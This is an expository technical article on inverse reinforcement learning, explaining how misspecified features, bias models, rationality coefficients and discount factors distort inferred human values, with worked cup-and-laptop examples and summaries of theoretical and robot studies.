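# Missing features or human error: choosing the right fix when an AI system infers values wrongly

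## Two reasons a model of someone's values can fail, and the fix for each

Value inference means using a person's behaviour to estimate what they want. That behaviour can be choices, demonstrations of a task, corrections to a machine, or ratings. Engineers use value inference because people find it hard to write down what they want as instructions. Few drivers could say how much extra distance they would accept to avoid a steep hill, but their trips show it. The best-studied version is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a numerical score and searches for behaviour that earns a high one, while IRL starts with behaviour and searches for the score that best explains it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) write that the largest published application they know of is a study of 110 million Google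 Maps trips, which estimated how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

The score is a reward function, a rule that ranks outcomes by how much the person wants them, and the system uses it to represent the person's values. A simpler system could just copy the person's behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give the usual reason for inferring a reward function instead: designers often do not know where the system will have to act, and with a reward function it can work out what to do in surroundings the person never demonstrated. An inferred reward function therefore has to do more than predict the recorded choices. If it reproduces them for the wrong reasons, it will fit the records but fail in the new surroundings for which the designers wanted it.

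### From behaviour to values

A reward function needs something to score. Its raw material is a set of features, measurable aspects of a situation such as the length of a route or the distance from a laptop. In robotics the common form is a weighted sum:

r(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is a trajectory (the whole path the robot takes), each φ is the value of one feature along that path, and each θ is the weight the person puts on that feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table. Its three features are the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table, and the cup's closeness to a laptop. The robot learns the weights from people, but the designer usually chooses the features. If a person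 cares about something that is neither one of those features nor a combination of them, no choice of weights will express it.

People also fall short of their own aims. They get tired, they misjudge, they do things the way they have always done them. So a system needs a second component, a bias model, which is its account of how behaviour departs from the best pursuit of the person's values. (Some papers use the word planner for the full rule that leads from values to behaviour.) By far the most common choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people pick better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

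P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

The sum is over every option c′ the person could have chosen, and β is the rationality coefficient. When β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) apply this same formula to several kinds of human behavior. When a person compares two robot motions, the options are those two motions. When a person demonstrates a task, the options are all the paths they could have traced. A person who shoves a robot arm aside has chosen that shove from all possible shoves, and a person who hits the off switch could have left the robot running. In each case, the analyst has to specify what the options were and what each would have meant for the robot's motion. The inference then works the same way.

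With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to a line of arithmetic. Divide one probability by the other, take the logarithm, and the sum cancels:

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = β·[r(A) − r(B)]

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, which anyone can compute by counting the choices. The right side is the gap in value multiplied by β. Rawat and Rust give the general version for sequences of decisions, in which an option's value includes its later consequences. They too conclude that choice frequencies determine the differences in value between options but not the absolute levels.

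The formula is itself slightly ambiguous because, as Bobu and colleagues note, doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. A strong preference pursued carelessly therefore produces the same behaviour as a weak preference pursued carefully. Bobu and colleagues resolve this by fixing the overall size of the weights, which is a harmless convention. The wider problem is harder to solve. No record separates what a person wants from their lapses, and the system fits the reward function and the bias model to the same choices. It can therefore often move part of the explanation from one to the other and predict just as well. Formal results confirm that behaviour alone cannot, in general, determine how much of the explanation belongs to each.

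### Two faults and two fixes

Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data, and misspecified if none does. Under some technical conditions, improving a well-specified model's predictions also brings its parameters closer to their true values. This is not guaranteed for a misspecified model, which can predict a person's observed choices well but still be wrong about the hidden quantity it was meant to estimate, here the person's values. More data of the same kind will not fix this error.

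One reason a model of someone's values can fail is a missing feature, which means the person cares about something that the reward function cannot express. The fix is to add the feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) lets the person teach it directly by guiding the robot from positions where the feature is strong to positions where it is absent. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person would start with the robot right above the laptop and move it away. The robot learns the feature from these traces, and the algorithm adds it to the reward function. This takes some work. When *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested this kind of method on a robot arm, the person gave ten feature demonstrations for each missing feature before showing the robot the task itself.

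A model of someone's values can also fail when its features are adequate but its bias model is wrong, because the person errs in a way the system does not allow for. The fix is to change the bias model and keep the features as they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a simple example in a grid with one reward near the bottom and another near the top. A person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the bottom because the top is beyond their planning horizon. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality can explain that path only if the bottom reward is not much worse than the top one, so it infers a preference the person does not have. Across the paper's simulated environments, using the wrong type of bias model harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did when the system knew which type it was.

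Steinhardt and Evans give a more familiar example, procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and she does it on the last one. Their first model treats her as rational apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does the work, the estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it was before day one, because the whole sequence is now attributed to a high level of noise. Their second model allows for the possibility that Alice overweights the present, and it never assigns a high probability to her being indifferent. Both models used the same nine observations and could adjust the reward and the noise. They differed only in whether they allowed for this bias toward the present.

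Either fix gives the model more freedom, so it will nearly always fit the existing data at least as well as before. A better fit is therefore poor evidence that the designer chose the right fix. A model can also be very wrong about someone's values and still predict their behavior well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does dull work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person simply enjoys dull work predicts 99% of the days correctly.

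Both faults can also involve the same feature. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person wants the cup to stay well away from a laptop but is busy keeping it upright and clear of obstacles, so the demonstrations pass the laptop at varying distances. Merker and colleagues give each feature a coefficient βᵢ, which measures how consistently the person attended to it. Their formula uses this coefficient only as a product with the weight θᵢ. A product near zero can mean that the person does not care about the laptop or that they were not attending to it, and the demonstrations are the same in both cases. Adding the feature would not help here because it was already on the list.

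### Other causes that leave similar traces

A missing observation, which is a fact that the person saw when choosing but that the data do not record, is easy to confuse with a missing feature. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of doctors who always give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of all patients, and Treatment B to everyone else. If the hospital's dataset leaves out blood pressure, standard IRL will conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. The other explanation is that every doctor chose well and the dataset lacks their reason for choosing A. They argue that the choice between these explanations depends on whether one has more faith in the data collection or in the doctors. They trust the doctors more, and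 state this as an assumption.

The fix depends on whether the data includes the missing variable. If the file contains blood pressure but the reward function has no term for it, a designer can quickly add one. Otherwise, no feature computed from the file will recover blood pressure exactly, and someone has to collect it. Trying to add a feature anyway can make things worse. Steinhardt considers shoppers who want cold drinks on warm days, in sales data without temperatures. If another recorded variable tracks the weather, the model may attribute the effect to that variable. If not, its estimates of everyone's tastes may become less certain, or it may assign the drinks more similar values so that chance can explain the switching.

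A system can also infer the wrong values when it overlooks a person's false beliefs. Suppose someone walks to a café for a drink, not knowing that it has already closed. A system that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer some other motive, perhaps a fondness for walking. Steinhardt and Evans give this example and a harder one, in which a person takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. Hong and colleagues treat mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to one's actions as a kind of bias, which seems right. The fix is to model what the person believed, which requires no new term in the reward function.

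Sometimes the person never considered the alternative. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes they compared the two infers that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The error is in the set of options that the Boltzmann formula sums over, and the features and the value of β may both be correct. A person's skill can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning a task, so their early choices are a worse guide to their wishes than their later ones.

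The remaining kind of error is random noise, meaning slips with no pattern. The coefficient β accounts for these, but between two options, noise can only pull the choices towards an even split, never past it. If someone picks the worse-scoring option most of the time, over many occasions, either the scores are wrong or the errors are systematic. Economists would hesitate to use the word "noise". In the tradition that Rawat and Rust survey, the chooser makes no mistakes, and the choices look random because the chooser saw things that the analyst did not. Both interpretations give the same formula for the probabilities.

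### A cup, a laptop and two routes

In an invented example similar to the coffee-carrying task above, a person guides a robot arm that carries a cup across a table. The direct route is 2 m long and passes a laptop. The other route is 3 m long and keeps clear of it. Over many trips, the person takes the long route 80% of the time. The robot's reward function has one feature, route length, and each metre lowers the reward by one unit. β is 1 in this example.

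On length alone, the direct route scores −2 and the long route −3, so the log-odds of the long route should be −1 and the person should take it on about 27% of trips. The person actually takes it on 80% of trips, which gives log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386. The model's prediction is too low by 1.386 + 1 = 2.386 and has the wrong sign. Lowering β cannot correct this, because even at β = 0 the model predicts the long route on only half the trips.

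One designer suspects habit. Perhaps the person learned the job at a bench where a pillar blocked the straight line, and has gone round ever since. This designer adds a term of 2.386 to the bias model in favour of the long route. The term affects what the person is likely to do and has no bearing on what they want. Another designer suspects the laptop and adds a laptop-distance feature to the reward function, worth 2.386 units to any route that keeps clear of it. The two calculations are:

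- habit in the bias model: log-odds = (−3) − (−2) + 2.386 = 1.386
- laptop in the reward function: log-odds = (−3 + 2.386) − (−2) = 1.386

Both models now predict exactly 80%. A standard measure of fit, where lower is better, is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each observed choice. It falls from 1.113 for length alone to 0.500 for either repair, compared with 0.693 for the coin-flipping model at β = 0. Combining the two repairs fits equally well, because any habit term and laptop weight that add up to 2.386 give the same predictions.

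The two repairs lead to different behavior when the robot carries the cup by itself. It has no reason to reproduce the person's errors, so it drops the bias model and takes whichever route scores higher on the reward function. After the habit repair, that function still contains only length, so the robot goes straight past the laptop. The laptop repair gives the long route a score of −0.614 and the short route −2, so the robot goes around.

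The table gives the cost of each outcome, measured by what the person really wants.

| True cause of the long route | Bias model changed: robot takes the 2 m route | Laptop feature added: robot takes the 3 m route |
|---|---|---|
| The person cares about the laptop | loses 1.386 units | loses nothing |
| The person is following a habit | loses nothing | loses 1 unit |

If the laptop matters, the direct route saves a metre but gives up 2.386 units of safety, a net loss of 1.386. If the person was only following a habit, the long route wastes a metre on every trip. On these figures, a designer who cannot tell which is true should add the feature if the chance that the laptop matters exceeds 1/2.386, or about 42%.

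That threshold depends on the assumed β. If β is 2, meaning the person chooses more reliably, the same 80% implies a laptop weight of only 1.693. The loss from wrongly blaming habit falls to 0.693 units, the loss from wrongly blaming the laptop stays at 1, and the threshold rises to about 59%. A designer who thinks the two explanations are equally likely would then switch from one repair to the other because of the value of β, which these trips can't determine. More trips across the same table would not help if the rate stayed at 80%, but moving the laptop or asking the person why they go round might.

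## What theory says behaviour alone cannot settle

In the cup-and-laptop example, extra trips across the same table could not show which repair was right. Theorists have found that the ambiguity remains even when the observer is given every choice the person would ever make, so it does not arise only because the example is small and its data thin.

### A complete record of behaviour

In 2015, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the easy goal inference problem. A system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. The table does not show which actions are mistakes. Christiano thought the problem was still wide open.

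Christiano thought the hard part was the bias model. A system that only has to match a human expert can copy the expert, and a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But a system meant to outperform the expert has to know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Only the bias model contains that information, so he called it "the main affair". Standard machine learning is little help in finding it, because it selects models by how well they predict, and a model that predicts perfectly reproduces the person's mistakes too. He accepted that a simple bias model is close enough to the truth in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but did not expect the same for designing a city or running a company.

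*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises this worry as a theorem. It assumes the observer fully knows the surroundings and the person's policy, the rule that gives the person's action in every situation. A planner p is any function that turns a reward function R into a policy, so it includes all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π.

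The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. A complete record of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. This is a failure of identifiability, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not single out one explanation. It is also dangerous when a machine acts on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a related theorem that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

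They single out three explanations as degenerate. The table applies these to an invented person who eats fruit at lunch and crisps at night, and compares them with the explanation most people would give.

| Planner | What the person wants | How they choose | What a machine serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | fruit at lunch, crisps at night | always take what they want most | serve the same meals |
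| Reversed | crisps at lunch, fruit at night | always take what they want least | swap the meals |
| Indifferent | nothing in particular | follow a fixed routine | serve anything |
| Ordinary | healthy food | choose well at lunch, give in at night | serve fruit at both |

All four rows predict the meals perfectly, so the meals give no reason to prefer one row over another. A dietician would probably pick the last one without hesitation, but because of what dieticians know about people.

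### Why simpler explanations do not help

The usual way out of this sort of trouble is Occam's razor: among explanations that fit equally well, prefer the simplest. A planner that chooses whatever the person wants least sounds contrived, so one might expect the razor to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it does not. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and the argument goes like this:

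- Every explanation contains the behaviour. Anyone with a program for p and R can apply one to the other and obtain π, at the cost of a short extra instruction. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
- Each degenerate explanation is the program for π plus a few lines. The indifferent planner needs only an instruction to ignore its input and return π. The perfect planner takes the action with the highest score, and its reward function gives 1 to whatever π would do and 0 to everything else.
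- The degenerate explanations are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible length.

Behaviour alone cannot settle even the sign of the reward function. We can start from the ordinary explanation of the meals and reverse the reward function, so that the person wants to ruin their health. If we also reverse the planner, so that it treats every reward function as its opposite, the two changes cancel and the new pair yields the same meals. Describing the new pair takes little more than two extra minus signs.

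Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. A full explanation has to include the size of each bias and how that size varies. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to settle what counts as a mistake. Cultures differ on this, and people sometimes change their minds about it after hearing an argument. π contains none of this information. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation might at best be a few lines shorter than the degenerate ones, which would be little reason to trust it.

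Other measures of simplicity do no better. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent planner is still about as simple, because it only has to run π. Limiting the length of the reward function alone, or of the planner alone, favours the degenerate pairs, because each has one trivial half. A rule that both halves be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but it would allow combinations that use the indifferent planner in some situations and the perfect one in the rest. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew which explanation was sensible.

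### Where a misfit can go

Nobody fits a model with every conceivable planner, so the theorem describes what data can do with no help from the analyst. Its bearing on the choice between the two repairs is clearer in the Boltzmann formula. Write b(a) for the pull that option a has on the person for reasons other than its value, such as habit. Then

ln P(a) = β·r(a) + b(a) − constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now pick any number h(a) for each option, add h(a)/β to its reward and subtract h(a) from its bias term. Every probability stays the same. If the model's predictions miss the person's choices by some amount, a designer can enter the whole amount in the reward function, the whole amount in the bias model, or any mixture of the two. The 2.386 units in the cup-and-laptop example were one such amount.

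In practice designers restrict h(a) by adding a particular feature or a particular kind of bias, and each leads to its own predictions about other situations. These restrictions can distinguish the two repairs, but they come from the designer rather than from the observed behaviour.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the point to sequences of decisions and distinguishes behavioural from statistical misspecification. A wrong bias model is behavioural misspecification, because the person did not decide in the way the model assumes. Misspecification is statistical when the functions the analyst fits are too narrow to represent what they should estimate. A missing feature is closer to this second kind, because it leaves the reward function without a term it needs.

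A flexible enough reward function can always hide a wrong model of how a person chooses. If the person gives every action some chance, we can set each action's reward to the natural logarithm of its observed probability. For someone who picks A 80% of the time and B otherwise, A gets ln 0.8 = −0.223 and B gets ln 0.2 = −1.609. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, so a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 behaves just like this person. Because the exponentials add up to 1, the value of future decisions is zero in every situation, so the same method works for sequences of choices.

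A designer who keeps adding features will eventually fit the person's behaviour perfectly, however badly the person errs, because the reward function absorbs the mistakes. The resulting reward function is well defined but may not be the person's own. Designers who use a large neural network as the reward function are close to this point from the start, so they should expect a good fit even when their bias model is wrong.

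### Wrong bias models that do no harm

A moderately wrong bias model would matter little if it still gave the right values. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when it does. In their framework, a person with a true reward function acts by one rule while the system assumes another. With unlimited data, the system settles on a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed rule. The assumed rule is robust to the error if that reward function is always equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, or only that they agree on which policies are best.

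A system that uses the Boltzmann model can still infer the whole order correctly if it has the wrong β, but not if anything else in the model is wrong. If it assumes half the true β, it infers gaps in value twice as large as the real ones, which leaves the order unchanged. (β mattered in the cup-and-laptop example only because the weight on length was fixed beforehand, so the whole error fell on the laptop.) The error in β also has to be the same everywhere. Someone who is careful in the morning and careless at night has no single β, and a system that assumes one will misjudge how the morning's stakes compare with the night's.

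If the system only has to get the best policies right, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. It is safe with anyone who has some chance of taking each action and takes the best one most often, including the person who is careless at night. It is unsafe when a person's most frequent choice is a mistake, which is when a designer most needs a bias model. A system that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error in that assumption, whichever meaning of equivalence applies.

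A system that misjudges how impatient a person is can infer their values wrongly. Models of sequential choice include a discount factor γ, the weight on a reward one step away relative to a reward now. A person might choose between a small treat worth 1 now and a large one worth 2 in two days. If their γ is 0.7 per day, the large treat counts for 0.7² × 2 = 0.98, and they take the small one slightly more than half the time. A system that assumes γ = 0.9 fits the same choices by solving 0.81 × R = 0.98, and infers that the large treat is worth only 1.21. If the impatience was a lapse, the system should plan for the person with γ = 0.9, which makes waiting worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. But because it has undervalued the large treat, it calculates that waiting is worth 0.98 and takes the small treat, worth 1.

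Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor γ is wrong, or if the system is wrong about how actions change the world, none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee even that the inferred reward function has the right optimal policies. Limiting the candidate reward functions can remove some of these failures, but only if the limits happen to exclude every misleading candidate.

### Small errors in the bias model

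These tests are all-or-nothing, but a designer with an imperfect model also needs to know how much damage its errors do. Hong and colleagues prove two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.

The discouraging theorem concerns continuous actions, such as how far to push a lever. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the model in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for this person is more than half the largest possible. In the paper's example, actions run from 0 to 1, and a single number θ describes which end the person prefers. The dataset has one action, at 1, so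 a system that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the person prefers the high end. The person actually prefers the low end but greatly overvalues a tiny range of actions around 1. If that range is narrow enough, the person almost never acts inside it, so the assumed model is almost exactly right. The inference is still wrong because the one recorded action falls inside that range.

The encouraging theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, has to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Under this condition,

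expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the divergence averaged over the situations the person actually meets. Halving D halves the bound, so work on a better human model pays off in better rewards.

Both theorems can hold because their assumptions differ. The discouraging one fixes the data first, then lets an adversary design the person around them. The encouraging one averages over the data a given person would produce, and a typical record from the lever-pusher contains nothing in the sliver. Log-concavity also rules out the sudden spike that the sliver example depends on, but it excludes some ordinary behaviour too. Hong and colleagues give a nine-square grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so a person who plans sensibly on that grid violates the condition.

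Their experiments agree with the encouraging theorem. In simulated grids, a simulated person could head past lava for a goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, with a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction at each step. Making this person more short-sighted, or more confident of not slipping, moved their behaviour away from the assumed model, but the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than that divergence. The team also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a craft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads off to one side. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards an imitation of the real players.

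The experiments are better evidence than the bound, which can be very loose. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. With their grid's five actions, a top reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. The reward parameter ranged from 1 to 4, so its squared error cannot exceed 9 in any case, and the guarantee excludes nothing unless c is above 111.

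Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure reward error differently. They object that the squared distance between two reward functions can be tiny even when the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own measure doesn't depend on the overall size of the rewards, and is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when they are exact opposites.

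If someone picks A over B 50.1% of the time, the Boltzmann model with β at 1 puts the reward for A 0.004 above the reward for B. At 49.9%, it puts B ahead by the same amount. The squared distance between the two inferences is 0.000064, but the distance on Skalse and Abate's measure is 1, the maximum. Which figure is more useful depends on the next task. A helper that makes this choice once could lose only 0.004 units of reward, while one that makes it 10,000 times could lose 40. On Skalse and Abate's measure, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce nearly the largest possible error, both for the Boltzmann model and for every other model that is a continuous function of the reward.

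They also prove that any error in the discount factor γ, however small, can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. The reason is potential shaping, a family of reward terms that cancel out. Suppose every situation s has an arbitrary number Φ(s), and each step from s to s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). For a person who discounts at exactly γ, these extras cancel along any path except for a fixed amount at the start, so they never affect behaviour and no record of behaviour can reveal them. If the discount factor is off by 0.001, a remainder of 0.001 × Φ(s′) is left at every step. When Φ(s′) is 10,000, that is 10 units, enough to outweigh ordinary rewards of 1 or 2.

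Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a single reward function fits best. Each of their experiments had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so huge cancelling terms could not arise. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the candidate reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true one stays among the candidates. All of these theorems about wrong bias models assume that the true reward function is a candidate, so none of them covers a missing feature. A designer who shortens the feature list to guard against errors in the bias model makes a missing feature more likely.

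### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Engineers have to state theirs explicitly, and each assumption has drawbacks.

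One option is to fix the value of something in advance. Economists often set the reward of doing nothing to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this: in every situation s, the analyst picks a set of weights μ over the actions and declares the weighted average reward,

Σ μ(a|s)·r(s,a) = g(s)

where g(s) is a known number. Exactly one reward function then fits the behaviour. The price is that someone has to know g(s) for every situation. Zero for an untreated cold and zero for untreated sepsis cannot both be right. The result also depends on the Boltzmann model, so the one reward function that fits may still contain the person's mistakes.

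Designers can skip this step if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Every reward function that fits the behaviour under the model then gives the same differences in value between policies, so any of them will do for choosing a policy. The declared value matters when the dynamics change, and designers usually want a reward function for new surroundings. Skalse and Abate show that without a declared value, even a correct standard model cannot guarantee the correct optimal policies once the dynamics or the discount factor changes.

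Another option is to state how far each person falls short without saying how they err. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators and sets an upper limit on how much reward each one loses compared with the best policy. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and the method keeps those that satisfy all the limits.

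Suppose the rewards of A and B add up to 1, and someone takes A 80% of the time and loses at most 0.1 on average by not always choosing the better option. If A is better by x, they lose 0.2x, so x is at most 0.5. If B is better by x, they lose 0.8x, so x is at most 0.125. So either option could be better. Adding a colleague who always takes A and loses at most 0.05 narrows the range, because B can then be better by no more than 0.05.

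Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never widens the set of possible reward functions. The set is guaranteed to shrink when a new demonstrator has a small enough limit and spends enough time in situations nobody else visited. With sufficient coverage, it can come close to the reward functions that fit a perfect demonstrator, even if none of the demonstrators is nearly perfect. It also comes close when some blend of their behaviour is nearly perfect and their limits are small. Even then, two common alternatives, giving each demonstrator their own β and ranking the demonstrators, keep a constant error on some datasets. Methods that maximise likelihood tend to give high rewards to frequent actions, which are not always good.

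The drawback is that whoever sets the limits must already know something about the person's true reward function, because a loss of 0.1 is measured by that function. A limit that is too loose excludes very little, while one that is too tight excludes the true reward function, and the theorems hold only if this never happens. The method also leaves a choice at the end, because a reward function that scores everything equally satisfies every limit.

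Another approach is to examine how the person decides, as well as what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. She calls in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code would show which reward function she had, since the program that wants money estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, while the one that wants to flatter Bob estimates them from his manner and calls when they are bad. However, the reader has to assume that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents it. For a human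 Alice, someone would first have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain.

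## Robot and simulation studies of bias models that absorb missing features

When a feature is missing, the person's true reward function is not among the candidates, so none of them fully fits the person's behavior. If β is free to vary, the model often compensates by treating the person as less rational, which improves the fit.

In the cup-and-laptop example, the robot knows only the length of each route, and the person takes the longer one on 80% of trips. The table shows how well the length-only model fits as β falls, by the same measure as before (lower is better).

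| β | Predicted share of long routes | Measure of fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.727 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.113 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.874 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |

The best value is 0, so the model treats someone who goes round the laptop for a good reason as if they were choosing by coin toss. The record doesn't fit this, because a coin would produce 40 or more long routes in 50 trips only about once in 84,000 tries. Either the laptop or a habit is consistently influencing the person's choice.

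β falls to 0 only because the robot takes it for granted that shorter is better. If the weight on length could be negative, the robot would fit the 80% perfectly by concluding that the person likes long routes.

### Reading β as the robot's confidence

A low β can also be a sign that the robot's own model is wrong. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) called β a rationality coefficient. In the extended 2020 version, Bobu and colleagues renamed it "situational confidence", meaning how well the robot's features can explain what the person just did. β has the same place in the Boltzmann formula under both names, but the new name leaves open the possibility that the person acted well and the robot's list of features is too short.

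Their robot holds a joint belief over β and the weights θ. After each demonstration, it multiplies its belief in every pair (θ, β) by the demonstration's probability under that pair, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Larger weights can offset a smaller β, so β is meaningful only if the weights have a fixed overall size. Every θ therefore has a length of 1 (its squared weights add up to 1).

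In this scheme a vector of length 1 cannot be all zeros, so the robot can represent a person who is indifferent to every feature on its list only by setting β to 0. It does this both for someone guided entirely by a missing feature and for someone who moves at random.

An invented example shows what estimating β changes. A robot considers two wishes a person might have, keeping a cup away from a laptop or keeping it low over the tabletop. The person actually wants the cup kept away from their body, but the robot has no feature for that. The person always demonstrates path C. The table shows how much less reward each path earns than the best path under each wish.

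| Path | Loss if the wish is to avoid the laptop | Loss if the wish is to stay low |
|---|---|---|
| A: wide of the laptop | 0 | 3 |
| B: low over the table | 3 | 0 |
| C: wide of the person's body | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the robot starts with even odds on the two wishes and a fixed β of 3. One demonstration of C makes it 95% sure that the person wants to avoid the laptop, and three make it 99.99% sure. Yet a person with that wish and that β would choose C only about once in 400 trips. The robot is sure because it compares only the two wishes, and the other one makes C even less likely.

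Now β can be 0, 1 or 3, all equally likely at the start. After three demonstrations of C, the robot assigns 98% probability to β = 0 and 51% to the laptop wish, which is close to its starting probability. Three demonstrations of A, which one of the wishes it considers can explain, would make it 98% sure of the laptop wish, with 3 as the most likely β.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian IRL methods, which keep a probability for each candidate reward function, still need the designer to choose a fixed β. It leaves estimating β along with the other unknowns to future work. In its gridworld tests, setting β slightly too low did less harm than setting it slightly too high, especially with few demonstrations. A low β gives each choice less weight, which protects against reading too much into a small sample.

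### Three demonstrations and twelve people

Bobu and colleagues first tried joint inference on three demonstrations with the cup-carrying arm, using efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop as features. The inference covered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. It could not sum over every possible path, so it used a sample of 1,500.

- For the first demonstration, a computer calculated the best path for keeping the cup close to the table. The robot found the right weights and gave them the highest β.
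- In the second, a real person guided the arm with the same aim, and less precisely. The robot still found the right weights, but with a lower β and less certainty.
- The third was another computed path, the best one for keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not on the robot's list. The robot spread its belief almost evenly over all 19 sets of weights, at the lowest values of β.

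The third path contained no errors, yet it got a much lower β than the imperfect human path. The belief about the weights distinguishes the two cases. The correct weights were still the most probable when noise lowered β, but no set of weights stood out when the feature was missing.

The team then asked 12 people to guide the arm as it moved a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The team told the participants what to care about, so it knew in each case whether the robot had the relevant feature.

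| What people had to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred from all 12 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | Right weights, β about 1 |
| Keep away from their own body | No | No clear weights, lowest β |
| The same, from a different starting position | No, but some paths also avoided the laptop | Low β, with laptop avoidance slightly ahead |
| Keep close to the table | Yes, but defined in an unnatural way | Right weights, fairly high β |

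In the laptop task, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β when the robot evaluated each one separately. The other two came too close to the laptop, and those two alone lowered the most likely β for the whole group from about 100 to about 1. A moderate β can therefore come from a group in which most people are careful and a few are not.

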